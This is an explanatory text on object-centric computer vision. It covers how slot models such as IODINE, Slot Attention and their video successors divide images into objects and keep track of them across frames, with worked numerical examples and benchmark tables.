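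On the test of naming objects' properties, MESH raised Slot Attention's score from 94.3% to 99.4%. A version without tie-breaking, which only made the slots' competition for patches more thorough, reached 98.9%, so most of the gain came from the more thorough competition. Tie-breaking mattered much more on pairs of video frames, most of which had at least two more objects in the second frame than in the first. There, the average overlap with the true outlines was 54.4% with MESH, 12.2% with ordinary Slot Attention and 7.0% with the version without tie-breaking. All these scenes were computer-generated, and Zhang and colleagues did not test MESH on photographs.

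## Inferring the objects in a single image

Once the slots differ, a network still needs a rule for assigning pixels to them. One line of work takes the rule from probability theory, assuming that K hidden objects generated the image and inferring those objects from the pixels.

The hidden objects are **latent variables**, quantities that a model assumes exist but must infer from data. In the simplest version, each object k has a description, such as its colour and position, and each pixel has a hidden label for the object visible there. Given the labels, a program could describe each object from its own pixels, and given the descriptions, it could label each pixel with the object that fits it best. With neither, it can guess one, use the guess to estimate the other, and then keep re-estimating each from the other.

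### One round by hand

Suppose object k would give pixel i the brightness μᵢₖ. A mixture model treats the observed brightness xᵢ as coming from one of the K objects:

p(xᵢ) = π₁ N(xᵢ; μᵢ₁, σ²) + … + π_K N(xᵢ; μᵢ_K, σ²)

N is the bell curve, which peaks when xᵢ equals the prediction and falls off at a rate set by σ. The weight πₖ is the prior probability that a pixel belongs to object k.

Expectation maximisation (EM) alternates between two steps. The E-step computes an **assignment probability** γᵢₖ, the probability that pixel i belongs to slot k:

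γᵢₖ = πₖ N(xᵢ; μᵢₖ, σ²) / (the same expression added up over all slots)

The M-step then changes each slot's description to fit the pixels better, counting each pixel in proportion to γᵢₖ.

A small example has four pixels, with brightness 0.1, 0.2, 0.8 and 0.9, and two slots that each store one grey level. The slots start at 0.4 and 0.6, with σ = 0.2 and equal weights. The table gives the fit between pixel brightness xᵢ and slot grey level μₖ as exp(−(xᵢ − μₖ)²/0.08), the part of the bell curve that differs between the slots.

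| Brightness | Fit of slot 1 (0.4) | Fit of slot 2 (0.6) | Share of slot 1 | Share of slot 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.325 | 0.044 | 0.88 | 0.12 |
| 0.2 | 0.607 | 0.135 | 0.82 | 0.18 |
| 0.8 | 0.135 | 0.607 | 0.18 | 0.82 |
| 0.9 | 0.044 | 0.325 | 0.12 | 0.88 |

After this E-step, the M-step moves slot 1 to the weighted average (0.88 × 0.1 + 0.82 × 0.2 + 0.18 × 0.8 + 0.12 × 0.9)/2.00 = 0.25, and slot 2 to 0.75. Another round gives 0.16 and 0.84, and the slots then settle near 0.15 and 0.85, with the two dark pixels in one slot and the two light ones in the other. The slots have to start at different values here too, because slots that start equal stay equal.

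A slot that stores only one grey level groups all the dark pixels, even if they come from different blocks. Slots need richer descriptions to find objects, and neural networks can learn these descriptions.

### Learning what an object looks like

Reconstruction clustering, introduced by Greff and colleagues in 2015, places an object's border where the object's pixels no longer help predict the pixels beyond it. To measure predictability, they used a denoising autoencoder, a network that learns to restore images after random pixels have been changed. They trained it on black-and-white images of single objects.

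To separate the objects in an image, the method runs one copy of this network per slot, starting from random assignments of pixels to copies. Each copy receives the image with each pixel faded according to how much of it is assigned to that copy, and tries to predict the original pixels. The E-step then divides each pixel among the copies in proportion to the probability each gave to its actual value. If a pixel is white and two copies gave it probabilities of 0.9 and 0.3 of being white, the first copy gets 0.9/(0.9 + 0.3) = 0.75 of it.

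The method usually settled within 5 to 10 rounds, although the restoring step, unlike a true M-step, does not guarantee an improvement. On a score where 0 is chance and 1 is a perfect match, it exceeded 0.8 on four of six sets of images and 0.5 on all six. It could also group kinds of objects that the autoencoder had never seen. Its weakness was that a person had to supply training images with one object each. With training images of several objects, the assignments evened out until every copy had an equal share of every pixel. Giving each pixel entirely to its best copy prevented this, but the scores were lower.

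Greff, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2017), in *Neural Expectation Maximization*, removed the need for single-object images. Their slot is a vector θₖ of 250 numbers, and a decoder network turns it into a prediction μᵢₖ for each pixel. No formula gives the best θₖ, so the M-step takes a small step in the direction

Σᵢ γᵢₖ (xᵢ − μᵢₖ) ∂μᵢₖ/∂θₖ.

The bracket is the prediction error at pixel i, and γᵢₖ reduces this error if the pixel probably belongs to another slot. The last factor converts an error in the image into a change in the slot. Every operation is differentiable, so training can run 15 such rounds, measure the final error, and adjust the decoder's weights. The training objective also penalises a slot's predictions if they are specific about pixels that belong to other slots.

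On images of three simple shapes, this method scored 0.48. A version that replaced the M-step with a recurrent network, which learns how to update the slots, scored 0.83. Tagger, an earlier network with fewer built-in assumptions, scored 0.97 with about twenty times as many weights.

All these images were black and white, and the method's variants later failed on coloured ones. *Spatial Mixture Models with Learnable Deep Priors for Perceptual Grouping* (2019) points out the restriction that πₖ is the same at every pixel. A slot can therefore indicate where its object is only by predicting the right colours there.

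### IODINE and the evidence lower bound

Greff, Lopez Kaufman and colleagues (2019), in *Multi-Object Representation Learning with Iterative Variational Inference*, presented a model called IODINE that removes this restriction. Its decoder turns each slot zₖ into two pictures, one with the object's colours μᵢₖ and one with a mask mᵢₖ. The masks at each pixel are positive and add up to 1, and they take the place of the fixed weights:

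p(xᵢ | z) = m_{i1} N(xᵢ; μᵢ₁, σ²) + … + m_{iK} N(xᵢ; μᵢ_K, σ²)

IODINE also represents uncertainty. Ideally it would compute the **posterior** p(z | x), the probability distribution over the slots after taking the image x into account. That would require adding up over every scene that could have produced the image, so IODINE uses an approximation q(z), which gives each number in a slot a mean and a spread. It judges the approximation by the **evidence lower bound** (ELBO):

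ELBO = average of log p(x | z) over slots drawn from q − KL(q(z) ‖ p(z))

The first term is higher when the slots reconstruct the image well. The second, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far q has moved from p(z), the distribution that the model expected before seeing the image. It is zero if the slots hold no information and grows as they store more. The name comes from the identity

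log p(x) = ELBO + KL(q(z) ‖ p(z | x)).

The left side is called the evidence. The divergence on the right is never negative, so the ELBO can't exceed the evidence. Changing q to raise the ELBO brings q closer to the true posterior, while changing the decoder's weights to raise it makes the training images more probable under the model.

The second term penalises the model for storing information, so it favours compact descriptions over others that are equally accurate. When Greff and colleagues trained IODINE with only 3 or 5 slots on scenes of up to six solids, it had to put several objects in one slot, and the second term was much higher than with 7 slots. Adding slots after training did not make the model separate the objects.

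IODINE starts every slot from the same learned distribution and samples from it, so the slots differ. It decodes the slots, compares the result with the image, and calculates the gradient of the ELBO with respect to each prediction. A refinement network uses these gradients to compute a correction for each slot, and the cycle repeats.

The gradients include the responsibilities γᵢₖ that the E-step computes. For one pixel, the gradient of log p(xᵢ | z) with respect to μᵢₖ is γᵢₖ(xᵢ − μᵢₖ)/σ². In the grey-pixel example, the first pixel has brightness 0.1, and the slots predict 0.4 and 0.6. Slot 1 receives 0.88 × (0.1 − 0.4)/0.04 = −6.6 and slot 2 receives 0.12 × (0.1 − 0.6)/0.04 = −1.5. Both gradients push towards darker predictions, but slot 2's is weaker despite its larger error, because slot 1 accounts for most of the pixel. In one of Greff and colleagues' examples, two slots started on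 the same large cylinder, and refinement moved them to different objects.

IODINE segmented scenes well after three to five rounds. It could also represent a green sphere when its training images contained spheres and green objects but no green spheres. Its random draws let it reach several stable interpretations of an ambiguous image. Given an arrangement that three different sets of Tetris-like pieces could have produced, it settled on different valid divisions in different runs, though sometimes on an invalid one.

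### Slot attention

IODINE is slow because every round decodes the whole image and then runs a backward pass through the decoder. Slot Attention, from Locatello and colleagues, does the grouping without decoding the image.

An encoder first turns the image into N feature vectors f₁ … f_N, one per location, with position information added. The K slots s₁ … s_K start as random draws from one learned distribution. Learned weights map each feature vector to a key and a value, and each slot to a query, all of length D. Each round has four steps.

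1. Score every location against every slot: Mᵢₖ = key(fᵢ) · query(sₖ)/√D.
2. Turn the scores at each location into shares: aᵢₖ = exp(Mᵢₖ)/(exp(Mᵢ₁) + … + exp(Mᵢ_K)).
3. Average the values for each slot: uₖ = Σᵢ aᵢₖ value(fᵢ)/Σᵢ aᵢₖ.
4. Update the slot: sₖ becomes GRU(sₖ, uₖ), plus a correction from a small network.

The GRU (gated recurrent unit) is a standard component that calculates how much of the old contents to keep and how much new information to add. All the slots share its weights. Locatello and colleagues used three rounds in training.

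Step 2 is the main departure from ordinary attention. Slot Attention makes the weights at each location add up to 1 over the slots, while ordinary attention makes each slot's weights add up to 1 over the locations. Under the ordinary rule, two slots can both put all their weight on the red block. In Slot Attention, if two slots have scores of 2 and 0 at a location, their weights there are 0.88 and 0.12, and if the second score rises to 2, both weights become 0.5. A slot can gain weight at a location only if other slots lose it, which researchers describe as slots competing. The slots together also can't ignore any part of the image, because the weights at every location add up to 1. When Locatello and colleagues switched to the ordinary rule, results became much worse.

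Averaging in step 3 keeps slots that cover large objects from receiving larger vectors than slots that cover small ones. A plain sum made training less stable and lowered the scores.

Steps 2 and 3 closely resemble the E-step and M-step. They also resemble k-means, a standard clustering method that repeatedly assigns each point to the nearest of K centres and moves each centre to the average of its points. Soft k-means splits each point proportionally among the centres, as in the grey-pixel example. If the score in step 1 were −(xᵢ − μₖ)²/(2σ²) and the slot took on the average from step 3, Slot Attention would reproduce the table above exactly. When Locatello and colleagues removed the learned projections, the GRU and the normalisation, leaving a form of soft k-means, the grouping score on simple scenes fell from 98.8 to 75.5 out of 100.

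Slot Attention is trained much like IODINE. A decoder turns each slot into colours and a mask, and the network learns to reduce the reconstruction error. But Slot Attention has no probability model, so it has no ELBO and no penalty on the information stored in its slots. Locatello and colleagues note that the module itself does not favour clustering by object over clustering by colour or image region, and that only the training task leads it to group pixels by object. In one of five training runs on Tetris-like pieces, it divided the image into stripes. That run was easy to detect because it also had a high reconstruction error, but Zhang and colleagues observed other runs that reconstructed images well and still failed to separate the objects.

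In return, the method needs much less memory and computing time. On one graphics processor, Locatello and colleagues could train on 64 images at a time, compared with 4 for IODINE, and training on eight processors took about a day instead of a week. The module also works without a decoder. When they trained it only to predict the properties of the objects in a scene, its attention maps separated the objects with a score of 78, without ever receiving object outlines.

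### One object after another

Other models extract the objects in sequence. *Attend, Infer, Repeat* (2016) introduced AIR, in which a recurrent network places a window over one object at a time, encodes its contents, and infers whether there is another, so it also counts the objects. Its rectangular windows work better for compact objects on a plain background than for the background itself.

*MONet* (Burgess, Matthey and colleagues, 2019) uses masks instead of windows. An attention network gives the first slot a share of each pixel, the second slot a share of what remains, and so on until the last slot takes the rest. With three slots, if the network takes 0.7 of a pixel in the first step and 0.6 of the remainder in the second, the slots get 0.70, 0.18 and 0.12. After each step, the masked image goes to a variational autoencoder, a network that compresses its input into latent variables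 and learns by maximising an ELBO. All slots share the same autoencoder.

*Benchmarking Unsupervised Object Representations for Video Sequences* (2020) explains that MONet and IODINE assume the same process for generating an image but infer the objects in it differently. IODINE starts with a guess about the whole image and revises all its slots together over several rounds, so it can correct early mistakes. MONet does not revise its masks after making them.

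### Scores on simple scenes

By 2020 the standard test was CLEVR6, which shows plain-coloured solids on a grey background. Multi-dSprites contains flat coloured shapes that often overlap, and Tetrominoes contains three Tetris-like pieces per image. The table gives the adjusted Rand index, which measures how well two groupings of the same pixels agree, from 0 for chance to 100 for a perfect match.

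| Method | CLEVR6 | Multi-dSprites | Tetrominoes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slot Attention | 98.8 | 91.3 | 99.5 |
| IODINE | 98.8 | 76.7 | 99.2 |
| MONet | 96.2 | 90.4 | – |
| Ordinary network with ordered slots | 60.4 | 60.3 | 25.1 |

The 99.5 excludes the run that produced stripes. In the last row, Locatello and colleagues kept the encoder and decoder but replaced the attention with an ordinary network that fills the slots in a fixed order. This network's low scores are consistent with the responsibility problem.

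The near-perfect scores are less impressive than they look, because the index ignores background pixels. A slot that contained a block and a large piece of the floor would not lower the score. Slot Attention usually spread the plain background over all its slots.

Colour was not essential in these scenes. Slot Attention scored 98.5 on a grey version of CLEVR6, where shading and shape were enough. On white shapes on a black background, where overlapping shapes blend into one outline, Slot Attention scored only 69.4 and IODINE scored 64.8.

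### Why colour takes over

These results did not carry over to more natural images. When Greff and colleagues trained IODINE on ImageNet photographs, it mostly divided them into regions of similar colour. Karazija, Laina and Rupprecht (2021) studied the problem under controlled conditions in *ClevrTex*, generating scenes like those in CLEVR but covering the objects and the background with 60 materials, including brick, fabric and forest floor. They tested a wide range of unsupervised models, including IODINE, MONet and Slot Attention, and none segmented the scenes satisfactorily.

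Squared error explains much of this. Suppose the four earlier pixels now belong to two striped blocks, with brightness 0.1 and 0.8 on the first block and 0.2 and 0.9 on the second. If each slot can store only one grey level, grouping by block gives slots of 0.45 and 0.55. Every pixel is then off by 0.35, for a total squared error of 0.49. Grouping by brightness is wrong, but it gives slots of 0.15 and 0.85, with every pixel off by 0.05 and a total squared error of only 0.01. On plain-coloured blocks, the two groupings are the same, which is why CLEVR did not expose the problem.

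Real slots store more than one grey level, so the grouping depends on whether a scattered mask or a detailed texture is harder for the network to produce. Papa, Winther and Dittadi (2022), in *Inductive Biases for Object-Centric Representations in the Presence of Complex Textures*, tested this by repainting the objects in CLEVR and Multi-dSprites with elaborate textures while keeping the backgrounds simple. Each MONet slot collected pieces of one colour from several objects. MONet's masks come from a separate attention network, which can easily draw scattered regions and leave the autoencoder to fill them with plain colours. Slot Attention, which has to produce both the mask and the colours from the same slot vector, blurred the textures but kept the objects mostly together. Its reconstruction error was higher than MONet's, but its grouping was much better.

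Making the slot vectors larger improved reconstruction in both models but worsened MONet's grouping. Changing the architecture helped more, and a Slot Attention model with a larger encoder and decoder improved at both reconstruction and grouping. Papa and colleagues also trained small networks to predict each object's properties from its slot. The networks' accuracy depended strongly on how well the model had separated the objects and only weakly on how well it had reconstructed the image.

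The choice of colour channels adds to the bias. A pixel's red, green and blue values all tend to rise with its lightness. *Leveraging Color Channel Independence for Improved Unsupervised Object Detection* (2024) argues that a model that minimises error on these values therefore concentrates on lightness and neglects hue and saturation, and proposes making the model predict hue and saturation as well.

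Similar colours can also lead a model to group things that should be separate. *Illiterate DALL-E Learns to Compose* (2021) found that Slot Attention often put hair and the background in the same slot, and traced this to the decoder, which renders each slot separately and blends the results with masks. It replaced this decoder with a transformer that uses all the slots jointly to reconstruct the image, and found that the grouping depended less on colour. *Spotlight Attention* (2023) instead encourages each slot to take patches close to those it already has, which improved Slot Attention's results on ClevrTex by almost 10%.

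The original method does poorly on photographs. *When Slots Compete* (Chatzisavvas, Rigas and colleagues, 2026) reports that the method's average overlap with the objects in Pascal VOC is 24.6%, compared with 44.0% for DINOSAUR. Most later slot models reconstruct pretrained features, as DINOSAUR does. These features already differ more between objects than between the stripes on one object, so training favours grouping by colour much less. With DINOv2 as the encoder, three standard slot models scored between 82.7 and 89.4 on ClevrTex by the index that ignores the background. *ContextFusion and Bootstrap* (Tian, Yang and colleagues, 2025) still describes slot models as overly sensitive to low-level features.

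### Too many slots and split objects

All these slot models need a value for K, the number of slots, before they process the image. If there are too few slots, some objects have to share one, and if there are too many, two or more slots can divide one object between them, because the reconstruction error doesn't penalise the split. For the robot, the name A might then refer to a slot that holds only half of the red block.

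Extra slots make a model much worse at separating the objects in photographs. In *QASA*, Ouyang, Dong and colleagues (2026) trained a slot model on COCO's everyday scenes with 33 slots, enough for the most crowded picture, and used all of them for reconstruction. The model's average overlap with the objects was 25.5%. When a selection step chose which slots could contribute for each training image, the overlap rose to 36.7%.

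The selection procedure measures a slot's quality as the share of its total attention that falls on the patches it wins, meaning those where it has a larger share than any other slot. In the grey-pixel example, slot 1 wins the first two pixels, so its quality is (0.88 + 0.82)/2.00 = 0.85. A slot with thinly spread attention scores lower. The procedure adds slots in order of quality until they cover 80% of the patches, skipping any slot whose attention falls mostly on patches already covered. After training, all the slots compete as usual, and those that win no patches stay unused. On MOVi-E, a set of crowded computer-generated scenes, raising the maximum number of slots from 24 to 64 changed the overlap only from 38.3% to 38.7%.

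*MetaSlot* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) removes duplicate slots by comparing their contents. It maintains a list of 512 prototypes, typical slot vectors learned from the whole dataset. After a first pass of Slot Attention, it matches each slot to the nearest prototype. If several slots match the same prototype, it keeps only one of them, and a second pass starts from the remaining slots. In the same model with seven slots, the overlap on COCO was 27.7% with ordinary Slot Attention and 29.5% with MetaSlot. Without removing duplicates, MetaSlot reached 28.5%, so about half of the gain came from other changes, such as adding noise that fades over the rounds.

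On ClevrTex, MetaSlot raised one model's score from 87.4 to 92.4 but lowered another's from 82.7 to 77.6. Its matching rule also has a risk similar to that of category slots. Liu and colleagues show prototypes that correspond to people, trucks and umbrellas, so two people in one picture can match the same prototype. The method will then treat one of their slots as a duplicate.

Chatzisavvas and colleagues merge slots according to where they attend. For two slots with attention p and q at each patch, they compute the overlap

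Σ pq / Σ (p + q − pq).

Two slots that share every patch of an object equally have an overlap of 0.25/0.75 = 1/3, and two that share no patches have an overlap of 0. The method merges the most overlapping pair by averaging their vectors in proportion to their total attention, then repeats until no pair's overlap exceeds a threshold. Adding this step to a trained DINOSAUR model raised its overlap with the objects in Pascal VOC from 44.0% to 46.0%, and using it during training raised it to 47.8%. Switching off the extra slots without merging them brought no improvement, which suggests that each slot held information about the object that the other lacked.

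The table compares these methods by average overlap, with the Pascal VOC scores given by class. MOVi-C and MOVi-E contain computer-generated scenes of scanned household objects, with 3 to 10 objects per scene in MOVi-C and 11 to 23 in MOVi-E. SPOT is a later model that also reconstructs DINO's features.

| Method | Pascal VOC, classes (%) | MOVi-C, objects (%) | MOVi-E, objects (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
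| Slot Attention, from pixels | 24.9 | 26.2 | 24.0 |
| DINOSAUR | 51.2 | 42.4 | – |
| DINOSAUR with merging | 55.3 | 48.4 | 39.6 |
| SPOT | 55.6 | 47.3 | 40.1 |
| SPOT with merging | 57.4 | 49.5 | 41.4 |
| QASA | 57.9 | 46.9 | 39.1 |

Moving from pixels to pretrained features improved results far more than any of the repairs did. QASA beats SPOT on photographs but not on the computer-generated scenes. Ouyang and colleagues suggest that the number of objects varies less in those scenes, so a well-chosen fixed K already works. A small network also named objects in COCO from their slots more accurately with QASA (59.6%) than with SPOT (45.9%).

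The choice of score matters here too. Merging raised the adjusted Rand index on MOVi-E from 32.2 to 64.1, but SPOT's overlap on the same scenes rose by little more than one point. Chatzisavvas and colleagues omit the index from their comparisons because it favours models that use too few groups. This bias also makes the older CLEVR scores harder to interpret.

None of the three methods fully removes the designer's choice of K. That choice becomes a coverage target in QASA, a number of prototypes in MetaSlot, and an overlap threshold in slot merging, which Chatzisavvas and colleagues estimate separately for each dataset. Merging also works only on slots that attend to the same patches. If one slot covers the back of a chair and another covers the legs, with almost no overlap, they remain separate.

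## Keeping a variable on the same object over time

A slot that describes the red block correctly in one camera frame is of little use if a different slot describes it in the next. To carry out "put A on B", the robot needs A to stay bound to the red block while the block slides, turns and disappears behind a hand. **Persistence** means that once a network binds a variable to an object, the variable follows that object even if its appearance and position change. A variable that followed appearance might jump to a second red block when the first fell into shadow, and one that followed position would stay with a bare patch of table after someone took the block away.

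Research on human vision set the standard for keeping a variable on the same object over time. In 1992, Daniel Kahneman, Anne Treisman and Brian Gibbs proposed that the visual system opens a temporary record, an **object file**, for an object and updates it as the object moves and changes. In their experiments, letters appeared briefly inside several frames, the empty frames moved, and then one letter appeared in one of them. People named the letter faster if it had appeared earlier in that same frame than if it had appeared in another. Since they had already seen the letter in both cases, the extra speed came from its link to a particular moving frame. The file also persists when the object's description changes. Onlookers who cry "It's a bird, it's a plane, it's Superman" are revising their description of a single object.

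Infants seem to expect hidden objects to continue to exist. Jean Piaget hid toys and watched whether infants searched for them. Most do not until about eight months. In 1985, Renée Baillargeon, Elizabeth Spelke and Stanley Wasserman measured looking times instead. A screen swung backwards like a drawbridge, hiding a box behind it. Five-month-olds looked longer when the screen swung right through where the box should have been than when it stopped at the box. Some psychologists have since argued that the infants simply preferred the longer movement.

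### Predicting and correcting

Engineers track aircraft with a method known as filtering, which repeats three steps at every moment.

1. Predict where each object should be now, given its last estimated position and speed.
2. Decide which new measurement belongs to which object.
3. Correct each prediction towards its measurement.

Suppose the robot's estimate of A's position is 3, with a variance (squared uncertainty) of 0.1, and the block has been moving one unit per frame. The filter predicts 4. Because the block may speed up or slow down, the variance rises, say to 0.3. The camera then measures 4.4, with a variance of 0.1. The filter moves its estimate 0.3/(0.3 + 0.1) = 0.75 of the way to the measurement, so the new estimate is 4.3, and the variance falls to 0.25 × 0.3 = 0.075. If a hand covers the block for the next two frames, the filter has no measurements to correct its predictions.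 It predicts 5.3 and then 6.3, and the variance rises to 0.275 and then 0.475. A still refers to the block, but the block's position becomes less certain.

The general rule, for an object's state sₜ and the images x₁ … xₜ, is

p(sₜ | x₁ … xₜ) ∝ p(xₜ | sₜ) × Σ p(sₜ | sₜ₋₁) p(sₜ₋₁ | x₁ … xₜ₋₁),

where the sum runs over every possible previous state. The sum is the prediction, and the factor in front of it is the correction.

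Filtering also provides evidence, missing from a still image, about whether two stacked blocks are loose or glued together. Suppose a video shows the stack sliding sideways for 24 frames. Two separate variables need 48 horizontal positions to describe it, while a single variable needs 24 positions and one fixed offset between the blocks, or 25 numbers. Both descriptions reproduce the video, but the one with a single variable is shorter. If the upper block slides off in frame 10, one variable can no longer describe the rest of the video, and the longer description with two variables is justified.

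Common motion is good but not conclusive evidence that things belong to the same object. A loose block moves with the block under it if the hand moves gently, a moving camera shifts everything in view together, and a walking person's arms and legs move differently. Sminchisescu (2026), in *Generalist Open-World Temporal Perception*, notes that earlier computer vision systems that grouped things by motion needed hand-tuned rules for weighing it against appearance, occlusion and contact. A system has to accept large changes in one object's appearance and still separate different objects.

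### Slots in video

SAVi, which Thomas Kipf and colleagues introduced in 2021, turned Slot Attention into a learned filter. A predictor network, usually a small transformer, uses the last frame's slots to predict their current contents. Slot Attention starts from these predictions instead of random slots and corrects them using the new frame. The slot that held the red block therefore starts closest to the red block's features and will usually receive them again. SAVi can also initialize its slots in the first frame from hints, such as a box around each object, so a person can directly attach the name A to a slot.

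SAVi learns to predict optical flow, the motion of each pixel between frames. Its successor, SAVi++, adds depth measurements and works on driving scenes. Later models use pretrained features instead of these signals. VideoSAUR learns to predict how similar each patch's features are to those of patches in a later frame.

SlotContrast (2025) adds an objective that trains directly for consistency. It compares every slot with all the slots of the next frame, across all the videos in a training batch. The penalty is low when each slot is much more similar to its successor, the same slot in the next frame, than to any other. Suppose a slot's similarity is 0.9 to its successor and 0.6 to one other slot. If the network multiplies the similarities by 10 and converts them to shares with a softmax, the successor's share is e⁹/(e⁹ + e⁶) = 0.95, and the penalty, −log 0.95, is 0.05. If the two slots exchange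 objects and the similarities reverse, the successor's share falls to 0.05 and the penalty rises to 3.0.

*Rethinking Temporal Consistency in Video Object-Centric Learning* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) measured how much linking frames contributes on YouTube-VIS, a set of real videos with outlined objects. With each frame processed separately, the adjusted Rand index within single frames was 41.7, against 41.9 for SlotContrast, which links frames. Over whole videos, where a slot that changes objects counts as an error, the index was 12.1 against 32.1, because the slots in separately processed frames changed objects at random.

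Li and colleagues then removed SlotContrast's predictor and started each frame from the previous frame's slots unchanged. The score over whole videos rose slightly, to 33.0. They conclude that persistence depends on matching slots rather than simulating motion. Their own model finds objects afresh in each frame and pairs the new slots with the old ones using the Hungarian algorithm, with no learned parameters for time. It gained 6.8 points on MOVi-E and 15.7 on MOVi-D, a related set of scenes. *Semantic Slots for Video Object-Centric Learning* (2026) also uses no predictor, and its model is trained only on still images.

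This result is only weak evidence against filtering, because a filter's prediction matters most when there is no measurement, and YouTube-VIS has short clips with few long occlusions. While an object stays visible and moves only a little per frame, predicting no change works well. Matching consecutive frames can't help with an object that is missing from one of them.

Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Occam's Razor*, point out a related weakness of the contrastive objective. The objective relies on objects in successive frames matching one to one, which fails when an object enters or leaves. They instead build consistency into the model's design, so it can learn from reconstruction error alone.

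### Objects that cross

Suppose two identical discs start at positions 3 and 7 and move towards each other at one unit per frame. They meet at 5, and in the next frame there are discs at 4 and 6. A slot that stores only a position is equally far from both, and the discs look the same, so appearance doesn't help. A slot that also stores a velocity predicts 6 for the disc that started at 3, as if the discs had passed through each other. But if the discs had bounced, the video would be the same and each slot would now be on the wrong disc. People usually see the discs pass, but a click at the moment of contact makes many of them see a bounce.

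A filter that chooses the assignment frame by frame carries any mistake into later frames. One solution is to treat the assignment as unknown and keep revising it until it fits several frames together. Kaltenberger, Otte and Butz (2022), in *Binding Dancers Into Attractors*, did this for the moving points of a human body. They first trained a recurrent network to predict the motion of 15 body points, using 900 frames of one person walking. During training, each point always had its own input, such as one for the left hand and another for the right knee. They then presented the points in an unknown order and from an unknown viewpoint.

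The assignment is a 15 × 15 table in which the entry bᵢⱼ measures how strongly observed point j feeds role i. The model normalizes the same raw scores in two ways, once so that the shares of all points in a role add up to 1, and once so that the shares of all roles in a point add up to 1. Each entry is the square root of the product of its two shares. For example, if point 7 has a 0.9 share of the left elbow role, but that role has only a 0.4 share of point 7 because the point fits the left knee about as well, the entry is √(0.9 × 0.4) = 0.6. An entry gets close to 1 only if the point and the role fit each other better than they fit anything else.

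The network's weights stay fixed at this stage. Backpropagating its prediction error over the last ten frames adjusts the table, along with a rotation and a shift that correct for the viewpoint. The table starts nearly uniform and gradually sharpens. Kaltenberger and colleagues found that at least ten frames were necessary, which suggests that the evidence for the binding lies in how the points move.

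The model recovered the right roles for the original recording and for one of two new recordings of walking, but it kept a larger error on the other. In a harder test, the experimenters mixed in six points from people doing tai chi and modern dance, and added a row to the table for points with no role. At first the model left the walker's lower back without a role. After the experimenters reset the table to nearly equal values and let it sharpen again, the model gave every body point the right role in the two easier recordings.

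A second experiment used the silhouette illusion, in which a black outline of a spinning dancer can seem to turn in either direction. Each direction goes with a different assignment of left and right limbs. The model received only the horizontal and vertical position of each point and had to infer the depth. Once it had settled on one interpretation, the experimenters gave it the left hand's depth from the opposite interpretation. About 50 frames later, the model had swapped the left and right limbs and reversed the direction of rotation.

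The model can change a binding when later evidence contradicts it, but it starts from a list of body points instead of pixels. It also needs training data that labels every point with its correct role.

### Objects out of sight

When a hand covers the red block, no image patch shows the block, but a standard video slot model still updates the block's slot. Suppose the hand covers 100 patches, and at each one the hand's slot gets 0.95 of the attention and the block's slot gets 0.05. Slot Attention divides each slot's weighted sum of patch features by the slot's total attention, which is 95 for the hand and 5 for the block. Both slots therefore receive the same plain average of the hand's patches. The block's small share of attention doesn't weaken its update, so its slot starts to describe the hand.

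Nguyen, Tran and colleagues (2026), in *TSA*, analysed how this damage grows. Each update starts from a slot that the previous update altered, so the changes tend to add up. In one of their videos, a capsized kayak hides the kayaker, and the kayaker's slot moves to the hull. When the kayaker reappears, a different slot represents them. The decoder also contributes to the damage. It mixes all the slots with nonzero weights, so training adjusts the network to use a hidden object's slot to reconstruct whatever is visible.

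Their remedy, Temporal Slot Activation, gives every slot a number α between 0 and 1 at each frame. A small network calculates α from the candidate slot s̃ₜ, which Slot Attention has just produced, and from a running memory of the slot's history. The stored slot then becomes

sₜ = α s̃ₜ + (1 − α) sₜ₋₁,

and the decoder also multiplies the slot's weight by α before scaling the weights to add up to 1. With α near 0, the slot keeps its old contents and contributes almost nothing to the reconstruction.

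α has to be very close to 0 during an occlusion. Over 20 frames, an α of 0.5 leaves about a millionth of the original contents, compared with 67% for α = 0.02 and 98% for α = 0.001. When the model was trained only on reconstruction, about 80% of the α values were above 0.8. Nguyen and colleagues therefore added two penalties, one on the average of α and one on α(1 − α), which is largest at 0.5. The model receives no labels for which objects are visible.

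Nguyen and colleagues tested Temporal Slot Activation on OVIS, a set of real videos with crowded scenes and heavy occlusion, some of them 500 frames long. They measured performance with HOTA, which runs up to 100 and combines how well a model finds the objects in each frame with how consistently it keeps each one in the same slot. Temporal Slot Activation scored 36.2, while the best earlier models scored 8.1. The gap remained when the researchers sorted the objects by how long they had been out of sight.

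| Frames out of sight (OVIS) | Best earlier model | Temporal Slot Activation |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7.2 | 36.6 |
| 1–10 | 4.7 | 30.3 |
| 11–20 | 4.0 | 27.5 |
| More than 20 | 3.7 | 23.7 |

Protection from occlusion can't be the whole explanation, because the method also scored five times as high on objects that never disappeared (first row). It probably helps with those objects by switching off surplus slots. In one video without occlusion, three earlier models split a deer between several slots, while Temporal Slot Activation kept it in one.

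Removing parts of the method showed that the protected update matters most. Without either use of α, HOTA on OVIS was 7.4. Applying α only in the decoder gave 7.9, applying it only to the update gave 21.2, and using both gave 39.4 in the same single training run. On the short clips of MOVi-C and MOVi-E, the method beat the best earlier model by one point or less. Because it keeps old contents, it also has trouble with objects that gradually change shape or size over a long video.

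*Dual-State Slot Attention* (Tran, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) addresses the same overwriting by changing the average. It multiplies each weight by the square root of the slot's original share and does not rescale afterwards. In the hand example, A's total weight drops from 1 to √0.05 = 0.22, while the hand's drops only to √0.95 = 0.97. Using the full share instead of its square root suppressed moderately matching slots too strongly and gave worse results.

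They also split each slot into a local state for the object's current appearance and an identity state for what stays the same. An ordinary slot has to record every change of lighting and pose to reconstruct a frame, but should ignore those changes to stay recognisable. The identity state learns from the local one through a gated recurrent unit. The contrastive objective applies only to the identity state, which keeps that objective from distorting the record of appearance. Letting the identity objectives also affect the local state during training lowered the adjusted Rand index on MOVi-C from 68.6 to 56.9.

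On 53 MOVi-C videos in which an object disappears completely and returns, the new model scored 71.3 on that index. SlotContrast scored 47.4, and RandSF.Q, which improves the predictor by letting it use the next frame's features, scored 69.1. The new model was designed to handle occlusion, but its lead over RandSF.Q here was small. The lead was larger on real videos from YouTube-VIS, measured by HOTA.

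| Method | HOTA on YouTube-VIS |
|---|---|
| VideoSAUR | 16.9 |
| SlotContrast | 18.8 |
| RandSF.Q | 23.8 |
| Dual-State Slot Attention | 30.8 |
| Temporal Slot Activation | 44.3 |

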